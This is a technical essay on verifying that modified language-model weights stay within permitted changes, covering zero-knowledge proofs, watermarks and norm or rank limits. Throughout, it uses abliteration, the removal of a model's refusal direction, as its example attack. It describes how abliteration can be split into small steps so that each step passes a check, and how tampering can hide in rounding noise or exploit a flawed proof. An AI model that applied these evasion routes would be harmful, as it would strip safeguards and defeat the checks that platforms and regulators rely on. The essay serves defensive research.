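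A class of permitted changes might limit a change's size, its rank or the number of weights that differ. The verifier chooses this policy, perhaps to match a contract or a regulation, and the fine-tuner has to prove cryptographically that the new model satisfies it, without revealing the weights.

In their largest demonstration, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with a low-rank adapter. Their policy allowed changes of up to rank 8 in the 48 attention matrices (which control how the model relates words to each other) and set different limits elsewhere. All 48 matrices passed. When they lowered the limit to rank 4, the same model failed in every layer, so the verdict depended on the policy.

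Shang and colleagues say that their method enforces a policy and does not infer intent. It constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend combining it with behavioural tests. In Lin and Chang's terms, this is a check on method, or at least on the form of weight change that a particular method produces.

The permitted differences may also need to depend on the original weights. A more general form is

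*A*(*W*₀) = {*W*₀ + Δ : Δ ∈ *D*(*W*₀)},

where *D*(*W*₀) is the set of changes allowed for that particular model. Quantization needs this flexibility because the rounding step varies from one block of weights to another. With a step of 0.02, moving a weight from 0.0537 to 0.06 is ordinary rounding. In a block of much smaller weights with a step of 0.002, rounding can't move anything by more than 0.001, so a change of the same size would be suspicious. A limit of 0.01 on every weight would accept both. A limit of half a step, calculated separately for each block, would accept only the first.

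Even that limit is generous. It lets each weight take any value within half a step of the original, whereas simple rounding produces exactly one value. A much tighter approach is to define the set by the operation. For a quantization process *T*, Liu and Tsai write the set of legitimate outputs as

*A*(*X*) = {*T*(*X*; *E*) : *E* ∈ ℰ}.

Here *X* contains the original weights and the other conversion inputs, and *E* ranges over ℰ, the permitted build environments. If every environment produces the same bytes, the set has one member and the verifier only has to compare two digests.

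With older software, the set had several members. Liu and Tsai rebuilt one small Qwen model in four environments and got three different files, all honestly made. The published file matched none of them. Without a record of how the publisher made it, Liu and Tsai couldn't tell whether it came from a fifth environment or had been altered.

A verifier in that position could measure how much honest builds differ from each other and tolerate similar differences. Liu and Tsai worked out how much tampering this would allow in a model with about 1.1 billion 4-bit weights. An attacker could change about 200,000 randomly placed weights by one step each without being noticed if the verifier knew which pair of environments it was comparing, and about two million if it had to allow for five different pairs. Liu and Tsai also made a small, targeted edit that led the model to complete "the opposite of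 hot is" with "hot", even though each individual change stayed under the threshold.

Defining the permitted set by an operation leaves an attacker few options, but it causes false alarms whenever an honest person uses an unlisted recipe or environment. A distance limit can allow the results of recipes that nobody has thought of yet, but it also allows a vast number of models that no honest process would produce.

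### Changes made one after another

Many derivatives on public hubs are made from other derivatives, so a specification has to cover sequences of changes. PhotoProof does this for images. The designer can specify any set of permitted transformations, and anyone who applies one of them to an authenticated picture can check the existing proof and generate an updated one. The proofs reveal nothing about the earlier versions, so a viewer of a cropped photograph can verify that the crop was permitted without learning what it removed.

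Permitted changes can add up to a change that nobody meant to permit. If a specification allowed each crop to remove up to a tenth of a photograph, seven crops could remove more than half of it, and enough crops could leave only a face.

The arithmetic for weights is just as simple. Suppose each release may move the weights by at most a distance *e* from the release before it. After *k* releases,

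‖*Wₖ* − *W*₀‖ ≤ ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖ + … + ‖*Wₖ* − *Wₖ*₋₁‖ ≤ *ke*,

so ten releases can move the weights by 10*e*. They reach the full 10*e* only if every step goes in the same direction. Ten steps of length *e* at right angles to each other would move the weights by about 3.2*e*, and unrelated changes to billions of weights often come close to this. An honest series of updates may therefore drift fairly slowly, but an attacker can choose to go in a straight line.

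Abliteration can be split up in exactly this way. With *u* as the refusal direction and *W*₀ as one of the original matrices, an attacker could publish a series of versions

*Wᵢ* = *W*₀ − (*i*/*k*) *u*(*u*ᵀ*W*₀), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *k*,

each of which removes another *k*th of the model's ability to write along that direction. Every step has the same length, and the attacker can make it as short as necessary by increasing *k*. If the check compares each version with the last accepted one, it will accept the fully abliterated model at the end of the series, however small *e* is. The same trick works for any other destination. A rule that limits only the individual steps has, in the long run, no limit at all.

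The specification must therefore state whether the reference model is the original or the last accepted version. Using the original stops the attack, because the total distance from it has to stay below *e*. A publisher's own updates will eventually fail too, but the publisher can sign a new reference model. The choice also determines whether a quantized copy of an abliterated model passes, and it should fail when compared with the original release.

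A compromise is to limit the total change along each line of descent. The check adds up the sizes of the steps and rejects a copy when the sum exceeds the limit, even if each step was small. This guarantees that any accepted model is within that distance of the original. However, the check needs a trustworthy record of every intermediate version, and it can reject a model whose later changes merely reversed the earlier ones.

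The shape of the permitted set determines whether averaging two compliant fine-tunes of the release always produces a compliant model. If the specification allows any change of length up to *e*, the merged model complies, because the average of two such changes can't be longer than *e*. If it instead limits the rank of each matrix's change to 16, the average can have rank 32 and fail, even though both fine-tunes comply. In both cases, the result doesn't depend on whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

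A specification that permits two kinds of change separately may not cover their combination. Suppose it accepts low-rank fine-tunes and faithful 4-bit copies of the original. If a hobbyist quantizes an accepted fine-tune, the result is neither. Rounding alters nearly every weight, so the total change is no longer low-rank, and the rounded values come from the fine-tune's weights rather than the original's. To accept this model, the specification has to allow the two operations in sequence and state their order, because quantizing a fine-tuned model and fine-tuning a quantized one usually lead to different weights. Shang and colleagues list mixed-precision updates among the extensions their system still needs.

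## Watermarks built to survive some changes and not others

Engineers who authenticate photographs have built checks that enforce a tolerance. Most wanted to permit JPEG compression, which almost everyone applies to photographs, and to catch edits such as pasting in a different face. Many of their checks use a digital watermark, a pattern of small changes that a program hides in the picture. A robust watermark should survive any edit, so that an owner can recognise a stolen copy, while a fragile watermark should break if anything changes. A semi-fragile watermark should survive every change in the admissible set and break under all others.

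Lin and Chang's semi-fragile scheme, one of the best known, comes with a proof that JPEG compression alone cannot cause a false alarm. *Watermarking and Digital Signature Techniques for Multimedia Authentication and Copyright Protection* (Lin, 2000) gives the full account.

### An order that JPEG cannot reverse

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block's 64 brightness values into 64 frequency coefficients. One coefficient measures the block's average brightness. The others measure how strongly the brightness varies across the block, in patterns that range from a gentle slope to a fine check. This conversion loses nothing, because a program can turn the coefficients back into the same pixels. The saving comes afterwards, when JPEG divides each coefficient *F* by a step size *Q* and keeps only the nearest whole number. A program that opens the file multiplies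 by *Q* again and gets

*F̃* = *Q* · round(*F*/*Q*).

Each of the 64 positions in a block has its own step size, but in basic JPEG every block uses the same 64 step sizes. At quality 50 on the usual 100-point scale, the step sizes for brightness range from 10 to 121.

Suppose the coefficient at one position is 52 in one block and 31 in another, and the step there is 20. Dividing gives 2.6 and 1.55, which round to 3 and 2, so the compressed picture has 60 and 40. Both numbers have changed, but the first is still larger. If the coefficients had been 44 and 41, both would have become 40. Compression can make two coefficients equal, but it can never reverse their order.

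Lin states this as a theorem. Let *Fₚ* and *F_q* be the coefficients at the same position in blocks *p* and *q*. Then

- if *Fₚ* > *F_q*, then *F̃ₚ* ≥ *F̃_q*;
- if *Fₚ* < *F_q*, then *F̃ₚ* ≤ *F̃_q*;
- if *Fₚ* = *F_q*, then *F̃ₚ* = *F̃_q*.

Dividing both coefficients by the same step keeps their order, so the results *a* and *b* satisfy *a* > *b*. Rounding then moves each by at most a half, to whole numbers *A* and *B*. The difference *A* − *B* must therefore be greater than −1, and since it is a whole number, it is at least 0. The same argument applies to every later compression, so repeated compression cannot reverse the order, whatever step sizes are used.

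To protect a picture, a publisher follows three steps.

1. Pair up the blocks according to a secret rule.
2. At several positions in each pair, compare the two coefficients and write down 1 if the first is at least as large as the second, and 0 otherwise.
3. Sign the resulting list of bits with a private key.

The verifier checks the signature, computes the coefficients of the picture it received and compares the order of each pair with the bit in the list. If the two coefficients are equal, the pair counts as a match for either bit. If someone pasted in a different face, many of the pairs in that area will probably be in the wrong order, and their positions show roughly where the edit is.

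An edit could stretch a difference from 3 to 300 without changing the single bit recorded for that comparison, so Lin generalised the theorem to record whether a difference exceeds some threshold *k*. With a step of 20, for example, a difference of more than 55 can't shrink below 40. A publisher can constrain the picture more tightly by signing several lists with different thresholds, but this makes the signature longer.

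A separate signature file is easy to lose, so Lin and Chang also hid the bits in the picture itself. The publisher picks a step *Q*′ at least as large as any step that permitted compression will use, then moves a coefficient to an odd multiple of *Q*′ to store a 1 or an even multiple to store a 0. With *Q*′ = 20, a publisher could store a 1 by moving a coefficient from 52 to 60, which is 3 × 20. Later compression with a step of 16 would change the coefficient to 64. The nearest multiple of 20 would still be 60, so the verifier would read the bit correctly. A step of 45 would change the 60 to 45, the nearest multiple of 20 would be 40, and the verifier would read a 0.

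*Q*′ therefore determines how much compression the check permits. Lin suggests setting it from the table for quality 50 because, according to general advice on JPEG, qualities of 50 to 75 are merely acceptable. The check rejects a picture compressed below quality 50 as too degraded to count as authentic, even if nobody has altered what it shows.

### Why the check needed a margin

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real software rounds. A program that opens a JPEG file turns the coefficients back into pixels and rounds every pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Lin found that popular programs of the time, including Photoshop, also rounded at several points during the frequency calculation to save time or memory. A verifier that recomputes the coefficients from these pixels gets slightly wrong values.

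These errors matter most where compression has produced a tie. In the example above, 44 and 41 both became 40. After the pixel values are rounded, the verifier might compute 39.6 and 40.3. The pair now contradicts the signed list, although nobody has done more than compress and open the picture.

Lin and Chang dealt with this by ignoring small differences. Maeno, Sun and colleagues (2006), in *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization*, set out the rule explicitly. Let *s* be the recorded bit, *d*′ the difference between the two coefficients in the received picture and *M* the margin. The verifier accepts the pair if

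- *d*′ > *M* and *s* = 1, or
- *d*′ < −*M* and *s* = 0, or
- *d*′ lies between −*M* and *M*, whatever *s* is.

Lin ran twenty tests on one video clip, covering five kinds of recompression and editing. Three kinds caused no false alarms with a margin of 0, and the other two needed a margin of 2 to avoid them. Lin estimated that the strict version would miss between one in ten million and one in a thousand alterations of a typical size, while the version with a margin of 2 would miss between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Lin attributes the increase partly to the margin and partly to another difference between the two designs.

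Those estimates assume that alterations scatter the coefficients at random, but some common edits don't. Maeno and colleagues point out that a forger who paints plain background over an object brings every difference in that area close to zero, so all those pairs fall inside the margin and pass. The main fix they propose is to compare each difference with a secret random number instead of zero.

The margin was meant to allow for imprecision in legitimate software, not to permit small edits. But a verifier cannot distinguish a small difference caused by rounding from one that a forger kept small.

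### Error rates in published tests

Maeno and colleagues compared Lin and Chang's scheme with two improved versions, one that uses the random numbers and another that records more than one bit per pair. They made eighteen alterations to six kinds of image, including a portrait, a circuit diagram and a scanned document, then compressed the altered images to various degrees. The improved versions raised the detection rate by about 10% to 300% over the original scheme. None of the three schemes detected alterations smaller than the distortion caused by compression, and all did poorly when the compression was heavy.

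These tests had no false alarms only because the team set each margin to the lowest value that produced none on the test images. All the schemes had this advantage, so the comparison is fair. Someone checking new pictures would have to choose the margin in advance, and might get some false alarms or miss more forgeries.

Published error rates for semi-fragile image schemes vary widely. *Review on Semi-Fragile Watermarking Algorithms for Content Authentication of Digital Images* (Yu, Wang and Zhou, 2017) tabulates more than two dozen schemes. One raised false alarms in 13.9% of cases and missed 10.4% of the tampering. Another had no false alarms and missed 0.26%. A third, which was supposed to tolerate random noise as well as JPEG compression, had false-alarm rates of up to 20% and miss rates of up to 55%, depending on the test. Many entries in the table are blank because the schemes' designers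 reported only one type of error or neither. The designers also used different pictures and forgeries, so the table can't show which scheme is best.

Newer schemes learn which changes to tolerate from examples instead of deriving this from a theorem. In *Proactive image manipulation detection via deep semi-fragile watermark*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to hide a secret picture inside a photograph and another to recover it. During training, they applied simulated distortions to whole photographs and simulated tampering to randomly chosen regions. The networks learned to recover the secret picture everywhere except in the tampered regions. A user can then compare the recovered picture with the original secret picture to see where somebody has tampered with the photograph.

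The method wrongly flagged 1.2% to 1.8% of genuine pixels. In tests on photographs of faces, it found 70% to 73% of tampered pixels. It can miss some of them and still reveal a forged region, because the region contains many pixels and a user needs to notice only some. Zhao and colleagues also scored how well the method distinguishes whole pictures that are genuine from those that have been tampered with, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was between 0.91 and 0.94 when the forger had altered 30% of the picture.

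The tolerance depended heavily on the distortions simulated in training. On the same scale, applied to individual pixels, the complete system scored 0.98 on undistorted pictures and 0.97 after JPEG compression at quality 70. A version trained without the distortions scored equally well on undistorted pictures but only 0.70 after compression. Even the complete system scored only 0.73 on slightly blurred pictures. A learned check has to be tested on each new kind of processing, whereas Lin and Chang could prove that their check would tolerate an untested JPEG step size.

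Zhao and colleagues based their training on the observation that harmless processing usually affects a whole picture, while malicious editing usually affects part of it. This distinction doesn't apply to model weights, because the retailer's customer-service training and a fine-tune meant to remove refusals could both change the same matrices, and nearly every number in them.

### Fragile watermarks for neural networks

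Some fragile watermarks for neural networks resemble those for images. *DeepiSign*, by Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021), hides a secret message and its hash in a model's weights. It applies a frequency transform to each layer, much as JPEG does to each block of an image, and overwrites the last two bits of some less important coefficients. Each layer can hold about a kilobyte with little effect on accuracy. The verifier extracts the message, hashes it and compares the result with the hidden hash.

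Most of the others do not change the weights. The owner looks for inputs on which the model is so close to giving a different answer that almost any change to the weights will change the answer, and records the model's answers to them. A verifier later sends the same inputs and checks whether the answers match, which can be done even through an API. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by He and colleagues at Princeton.

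The calculation behind it is a first-order approximation. Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the score that a model with weights *W* gives to one possible answer for input *x*. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the new score is approximately

*f*(*W* + Δ, *x*) ≈ *f*(*W*, *x*) + *g*ᵀΔ,

where *g* lists how sensitive the score is to each weight. The owner can search for inputs with a large *g*, so that a small Δ changes the scores a lot. Alternatively, the owner can look for inputs on which several answers have almost equal scores, so that even a slight shift changes the winner. Some schemes do both.

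Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, took the second approach. They trained a separate network to produce 100 artificial pictures, called triggers, for an image classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes. The training minimised

*L* = *L*_cla + *a* · Var(*P*).

Here *L*_cla is small when the classifier gives each trigger the label that the owner chose for it, and Var(*P*) is small when the classifier gives the classes similar probabilities. The number *a* sets the balance between these aims. For one finished trigger, the classifier gave the winning class a probability of 24.5% and five other classes between 14.6% and 14.9% each. The verification rule treats the model as modified if even one of the 100 labels changes.

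To test this, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers to insert a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model give a wrong answer when a picture contains a certain signal. They used four sizes of the same standard design and trained only the last layer. When *a* was 100 or more, labels began to change in the first round of training, and on average only 23% to 56% of the triggers kept their labels over the whole run. When *a* was 1, no labels changed and the check missed the backdoor. In a harder test with 100 classes instead of ten, an average of 68% of the triggers kept their labels, and the share never exceeded 97%, so the strict rule still caught the change.

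All this work treats fine-tuning as an attack. Abuadbba and colleagues list it with two kinds of data poisoning as the manipulations *DeepiSign* should detect. *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, presents its watermark as a detector of malicious fine-tuning. This is reasonable, because fine-tuning is the usual way to insert a backdoor. But the approximation above does not depend on the trainer's motives, so a harmless Δ can change a finely balanced answer as easily as a harmful one.

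Quantization is also a problem. Gao and colleagues count compression among the unexpected alterations that a fragile watermark should reveal. They also mention that researchers often use quantization and pruning to test a watermark's sensitivity. An ideal fragile watermark would therefore reject all six test cases, as a file hash does. Its advantage over a hash is that someone can check it without access to the file.

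### Semi-fragile watermarks for neural networks

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, tried to make test inputs that would reveal attacks such as backdoors but not light processing such as pruning and quantization. According to Gao and colleagues' survey, this was the first semi-fragile watermark for models.

The method starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered in small, calculated ways to influence a model's answer. It adjusts an input *X* to minimise

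*L*(*F*(*X*), *T*) + α ‖*S*(*X*) − *S*(*M*)‖.

*F*(*X*) is the model's answer, *T* is the correct label, and *S* is the list of the model's scores for all the classes before it turns them into probabilities. *M* is an ordinary picture with the same label. The two terms control how close the input lies to the boundary between classes and how much it resembles a natural picture to the model. Almost any modification to the model would change the label of an input right on the boundary, while only a large one would change the label of an input that the model scores like an ordinary picture. The method aims for inputs between these extremes, so that quantization doesn't change their labels but a backdoor does.

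The weight α serves a similar purpose to the margin *M* in the image scheme, but there is no theorem to help choose its value. Gao and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that such settings are hard to choose for different situations.

Yuan and colleagues report that their watermark detects malicious tampering with up to 100% accuracy and tolerates accidental modifications with over 75% accuracy. The first figure is a maximum, so the detection rate was presumably lower in some tests. If the second figure is the share of harmless changes that the check accepts, up to a quarter of them could raise a false alarm, which would be far too many for a hub that receives hundreds of modified copies a day.

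Yuan and colleagues list fine-tuning, along with pruning and quantization, as an accidental modification that their watermark should permit. Yin and colleagues set out to detect fine-tuning, even though Zhaoxia Yin and Xinpeng Zhang are co-authors of both papers. The two aims are compatible if "fine-tuning" means ordinary training in one paper and training on poisoned data in the other. But then the semi-fragile watermark has to distinguish the two kinds of training by their effects on a small set of pictures. It can probably do so when the backdoor training disturbs the model more than ordinary training does. An attacker who trained gently could plausibly escape detection, and an honest developer who trained for a long time could plausibly be flagged for tampering.

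*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scheme that also hides information about each part of the model in the test inputs. If the model's answers become unstable, the verifier can extract this information to find which part somebody changed, with an average accuracy above 99.42%. This would help an owner repair a damaged model without replacing all of it. A verifier who has the reference weights can also find the changed part by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

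### From image classifiers to language models

Nearly all this research uses image classifiers, as Gao and colleagues noted when they called for work on text and other kinds of data. This matters because the watermarks rely on finding inputs near the boundaries between the answers on a classifier's short, fixed list. A language model instead writes its reply one token at a time and can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways.

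There seems to be no published test of a fragile or semi-fragile watermark against refusal removal. Research on marking language models has concentrated on ownership, which requires marks that survive changes to the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging as attacks that an ownership mark must withstand. That literature treats both a hobbyist who makes a 4-bit copy and a person who removes the refusals as potential thieves. A good ownership mark identifies both copies as descendants of the original but doesn't show which one still refuses.

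Many ownership marks are unintentionally fragile. One common type is a strange, fixed reply that the model is trained to give to a few secret prompts. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, observe that such replies often disappear after fine-tuning or quantization. They instead had the model add a faint statistical pattern to all its replies on some broad subject or in some language, such as French, and found that this pattern survived the usual modifications. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) adds that merging and changes to the system prompt can also weaken the older marks.

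A watermark that is fragile only by accident can't replace a semi-fragile one, because it may disappear from a harmless 4-bit copy of the model but remain in an abliterated one. Abliteration targets refusals, which are unrelated to a watermark made of a secret prompt and a strange reply.

A semi-fragile mark for this purpose would need prompts that can detect refusal removal in particular. One possibility is to use requests that the original model is almost equally likely to refuse or help with. Quantization would presumably push some of these towards refusal and others towards help, while abliteration should push nearly all of them towards help. A verifier could then check the direction of the changes as well as their number. However, the retailer's model would also shift towards help, and the hospital's might too if the prompts included medical ones. The mark would then be a small test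 of the model's behaviour, and it would need a rule for how much lost refusal is too much.

### Does quantization have an invariant?

Simple quantization of weights is almost the same operation as JPEG's rounding, and all the weights in a block share one step size, so Lin's proof applies unchanged to any two weights in the same block. With a step of 0.02, the weights 0.0537 and 0.0312 become 0.06 and 0.04, which keeps their order, while 0.0537 and 0.0515 both become 0.06. Some formats use an uneven list of permitted values instead of equal steps, but they still preserve the order as long as each weight goes to the nearest value on the list. Pruning that zeroes every weight below a certain magnitude also preserves it.

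The order is less secure between blocks, because each has its own step. Lin covers the equivalent case in video compression. If the original difference is at least *k*, the difference after rounding is at least

*k* − ½(*Qₚ* + *Q_q*),

where *Qₚ* and *Q_q* are the two steps. This can be negative, which means that a reversal is possible. A weight of 0.051 in a block with a step of 0.02 becomes 0.06, while a weight of 0.055 in a block with a step of 0.04 becomes 0.04.

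A publisher could use the invariant by signing a list of comparisons between weights in the same block. A million comparisons would take 125 kilobytes. Somebody with a laptop could then check a 4-bit copy without downloading the 16-gigabyte original. This check should also accept many legitimate copies that a hash rejects, because a slightly different step size changes the rounded values but not their order.

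A check without a margin could probably detect abliteration too. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and the refusal direction is spread evenly over the rows and is no more prominent in the matrix than chance would make it. Removing that direction changes a typical weight by about 1/64 of its size, which is enough to swap the order of some nearly equal weights. Rounding to 4 bits turns most of the swapped pairs into ties, but a few end up one step apart in the wrong order. For weights that follow a bell curve, a rough calculation gives about 200 such contradictions per million comparisons, while a 4-bit copy of the original would have none.

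A margin of a single step would hide all two hundred, but there are practical reasons to want one. Some quantization recipes adjust one weight to compensate for the rounding error in another, which can reverse their order in a copy that nobody has tampered with. The publisher would have to reject those recipes or ignore small reversals, much the same choice Lin and Chang faced with rounded pixels.

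Even without a margin, the check could only separate quantization from everything else, because fine-tuning for customer service and averaging two fine-tuned models also swap the order of nearly equal weights. Of the six test cases, the check would accept only the hobbyist's 4-bit copy. It would reject even the merge that may refuse everything the original refuses.

### Why fine-tuning is different

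JPEG and quantization follow published rules that almost completely determine the result, while the result of fine-tuning depends on the training data, the training objective and how long the training runs. A trainer who controls all three can move the weights nearly anywhere, for instance by training the model to imitate a different one. Any property that survives every possible fine-tune must therefore be shared by almost all models of the same design, as the number and size of their matrices are, which would make it useless for detecting tampering.

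Restricted forms of fine-tuning do have invariants. After LoRA fine-tuning, *W* + *BA* gives exactly the same output as *W* for any input *v* with *Av* = 0. If the adapter has rank 16 and the matrix has 4,096 columns, at least 4,080 independent directions have this property, whatever the training data was. This guarantee is as firm as the one for JPEG, but it can't distinguish LoRA fine-tuning from abliteration, which adds a rank-one matrix and so leaves the output unchanged for at least 4,095 independent directions.

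Lin and Chang's invariant was useful because most forgeries break it. Pasting in a face is a different operation from compressing a picture, and the new coefficients need not keep the old order. But the retailer and somebody who deliberately fine-tunes away the refusals may run the same program with the same settings on different data. A property that the program always preserves will be present in both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

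The remaining option is to learn the tolerance from examples. A developer could create a thousand harmless fine-tunes and a thousand harmful ones, then train a mark to survive the harmless ones and break under the harmful ones, much as Zhao and colleagues did with photographs. The mark might work well on the kinds of training data used in those examples. The trouble their system had with a slight blur suggests that the mark might do poorly on other kinds, and people fine-tune models on far more kinds of data than there are common ways to process a photograph.

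## Limits on how far and in what shape the weights may move

An auditor who has both the original and the modified weights doesn't need a hidden mark. Subtracting one set from the other shows exactly what changed, and the specification can set a limit on the difference. For a matrix with original weights *W*₀ and modified weights *W*\*, let Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀. The usual limits are

- bounded norm: ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of Δ;
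- bounded rank: rank(Δ) ≤ *r*, so that Δ is a sum of at most *r* terms, each a column multiplied by a row;
- bounded count, or sparsity: at most *k* entries of Δ differ from zero.

Each limit suits a particular kind of modification. Cautious training keeps the norm of the weight change small, a LoRA adapter fixes its rank in advance, and a repair to a few weights leaves the rest unchanged.

A rank limit needs its own small tolerance for rounding error. If a developer adds an adapter *BA* to *W*₀ and saves the sum with 16 bits per weight, rounding leaves a tiny error in nearly every entry, which gives the difference Δ between the saved weights and *W*₀ full rank. A practical rule would accept Δ = *L* + *E*, where *L* has rank at most *r* and *E* is no larger than the rounding error of the file format.

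### Proving compliance without revealing the weights

A retailer might refuse to show an auditor its model's weights, because they can retain details of customer conversations in the training data. Shang and colleagues designed "fine-tuning integrity" for this situation. It involves a provider who releases the original model, a fine-tuner who modifies it and may be dishonest, and a verifier, such as a regulator or a hosting platform, who sets the limits.

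The provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and some random numbers. Nobody can learn the weights from it, and the fine-tuner can't later claim that it was computed from different ones. The fine-tuner then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that the two committed models differ only in a permitted way and reveals nothing else.

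For the norm limit, the proof uses random sums. The fine-tuner's program gives every entry of Δ a random plus or minus sign and adds them all up. The square of this sum equals ‖Δ‖² on average. The program repeats this *m* times, and the fine-tuner proves that every sum lies between −τ and τ, where

τ = ε√(2 ln(2*m*/δ))

and δ is the accepted risk of error.

For the rank limit, the program turns Δ into a polynomial in two variables, using the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the coefficient of *X*ⁱ*Y*ʲ. If Δ has rank at most *r*, this polynomial is a sum of *r* products:

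*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *f*₁(*X*)*g*₁(*Y*) + … + *fᵣ*(*X*)*gᵣ*(*Y*).

The fine-tuner commits to the polynomials on both sides and then reveals their values at a random point. If the rank is higher than *r*, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at only a small fraction of points. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the chance that a false claim passes is below one in 2²⁴³.

For the sparsity limit, the fine-tuner commits to a list of the changed entries and the amount of each change. The proof multiplies every weight by a random number, adds up the results for each model, and checks that the listed changes account for the whole difference between the two totals. A single unlisted change would almost certainly make the check fail.

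The proofs stay the same size however large the matrix is: 67 kilobytes for the norm limit, 2.2 kilobytes for rank 8 and 15 kilobytes for a hundred changed entries. Checking one takes less than half a millisecond, and producing one for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes between 19 and 49 seconds. For the fine-tuned GPT-2, the fine-tuner took 6.2 minutes to produce a proof covering 73 blocks of weights, and the verifier took 10.5 milliseconds to check it. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the difference itself. At the speed measured for rank proofs, producing a proof for an eight-billion-weight model would take about four hours on one processor core. These figures come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography, so a finished system might perform differently.

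The GPT-2 policy also shows how hard it is to choose a limit. Outside the attention matrices and the token embedding, it allowed each block to change by a norm of up to 3.0, and the largest change Shang and colleagues measured there was 2.9. A verifier who had to set the limit before seeing any fine-tuned model would have had little basis for choosing it.

### Errors in two of the proofs

To be secure, the norm check must probably reject any change that is much too large. Showing this requires a lower bound on the chance that a random sum exceeds τ. The lemma that Shang and colleagues cite gives an upper bound instead:

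Pr[|*z*| > *t*] ≤ 2 exp(−*t*²/(2‖Δ‖²)),

where *z* is one of the random sums. In their appendix, they apply the right-hand side to the opposite event, |*z*| ≤ τ, which the lemma does not justify.

A simple example shows that the theorem itself is false. With their settings of *m* = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε, and according to the theorem, the check has a 99.5% chance of catching any change larger than about 1.35ε. But if the fine-tuner changes only one weight, by 4ε, every random sum is either 4ε or −4ε, so the check always accepts the model.

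Changes spread over many weights also pass the check. If such a change has norm 1.5ε, a random sum exceeds the 4.4ε threshold about once in 300 tries, so a check with 40 sums should reject about one such model in eight. Shang and colleagues report that theirs rejected 498 out of 500. A lower threshold could produce that rate, but it would also reject about one in six honest changes of 0.8ε, the size they used in their timing tests. They report no false alarms in 500 trials, so their program presumably differs from the one the paper describes.

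Averaging the squares of the same 40 sums would work much better. The average is an unbiased estimate of ‖Δ‖², and it is exact when only one weight has changed. With a limit of 1.2ε² on the average, the check would reject about 99% of evenly spread changes of size 1.5ε and fewer than 0.1% of those of size 0.8ε. A 0.5% risk of error would still be too high, because the random signs come from a hash of the fine-tuner's own commitments. A dishonest fine-tuner could keep making new commitments in private until one passed, which would take about 200 attempts. The rank and sparsity proofs have neither problem.

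Shang and colleagues also argue that proofs can be short only because the permitted changes have structure. Their theorem is that if a model may change in any way that affects at most *t* of its *n* weights, where *t* is a fixed fraction of *n*, then a proof secure against unlimited computing power must have a length proportional to *n*. In their argument, Alice and Bob each have a list of numbers. A short proof would let Alice send Bob a short message from which he could tell whether the lists differ in at most *t* places or at least 3*t*. They regard this as impossible, citing a known theorem.

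The lower bound is unproved, because the cited theorem covers a much harder problem. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008) proves that Alice needs a long message when Bob has to distinguish *n*/2 − √*n* differences from *n*/2 + √*n*. The paper also notes that a message of constant length is enough when the two distances differ by a constant factor, as *t* and 3*t* do. The theorem also assumes that Alice has only one of the lists, whereas producing a proof requires both models.

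This makes little practical difference, because the bound wouldn't apply to proofs that are secure only against realistic attackers. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, already produces a 192-byte proof for a norm limit. The main reason to exploit structure is speed. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, Groth16 would need about 11 hours, while the random sums need 19 seconds.

### Rounding moves the weights further than abliteration does

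Even a flawless proof would show only that the change to the weights stayed within the limits. Shang and colleagues state that this "does not guarantee correctness or benign behavior of the resulting model". A norm limit does bound how much the model's outputs can change, but they admit that this bound can be very loose.

A rough calculation shows how badly distance tracks safety.

1. Suppose a matrix's weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and a 4-bit format covers the range from −3*s* to 3*s*. Sixteen values make fifteen steps, so each step is 6*s*/15 = 0.4*s*.
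2. Rounding errors are spread evenly over a step, which gives them a typical size of 0.4*s*/√12, or about 0.12*s*. Quantization therefore moves the matrix by about 12% of its own norm.
3. Abliteration removes one direction out of 4,096. If the matrix writes equally strongly in every direction, that one carries 1/4,096 of the squared norm. The edit therefore moves the matrix by √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

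The first step slightly overestimates how far quantization moves the weights. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a common method that sets the step size for each group of 128 weights to the group's range divided by 15. A group of that size usually spans a little over 5*s*, which reduces the 12% to about 10%.

By this estimate, the 4-bit copy is about seven times as far from the original as the abliterated model, so any norm limit that accepts the 4-bit copy also accepts the abliterated model. An editor could remove about 55 directions from each matrix before moving it as far as rounding does. In practice, the abliterated model is even closer to the original than estimated, because the edit changes only the matrices that write to the model's internal state, as in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

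Rounding changes the matrix's output in every direction by about 12%, roughly at random, whereas abliteration removes the output in the one direction that matters for refusals and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. The norm sums over all the directions, so it doesn't show this difference.

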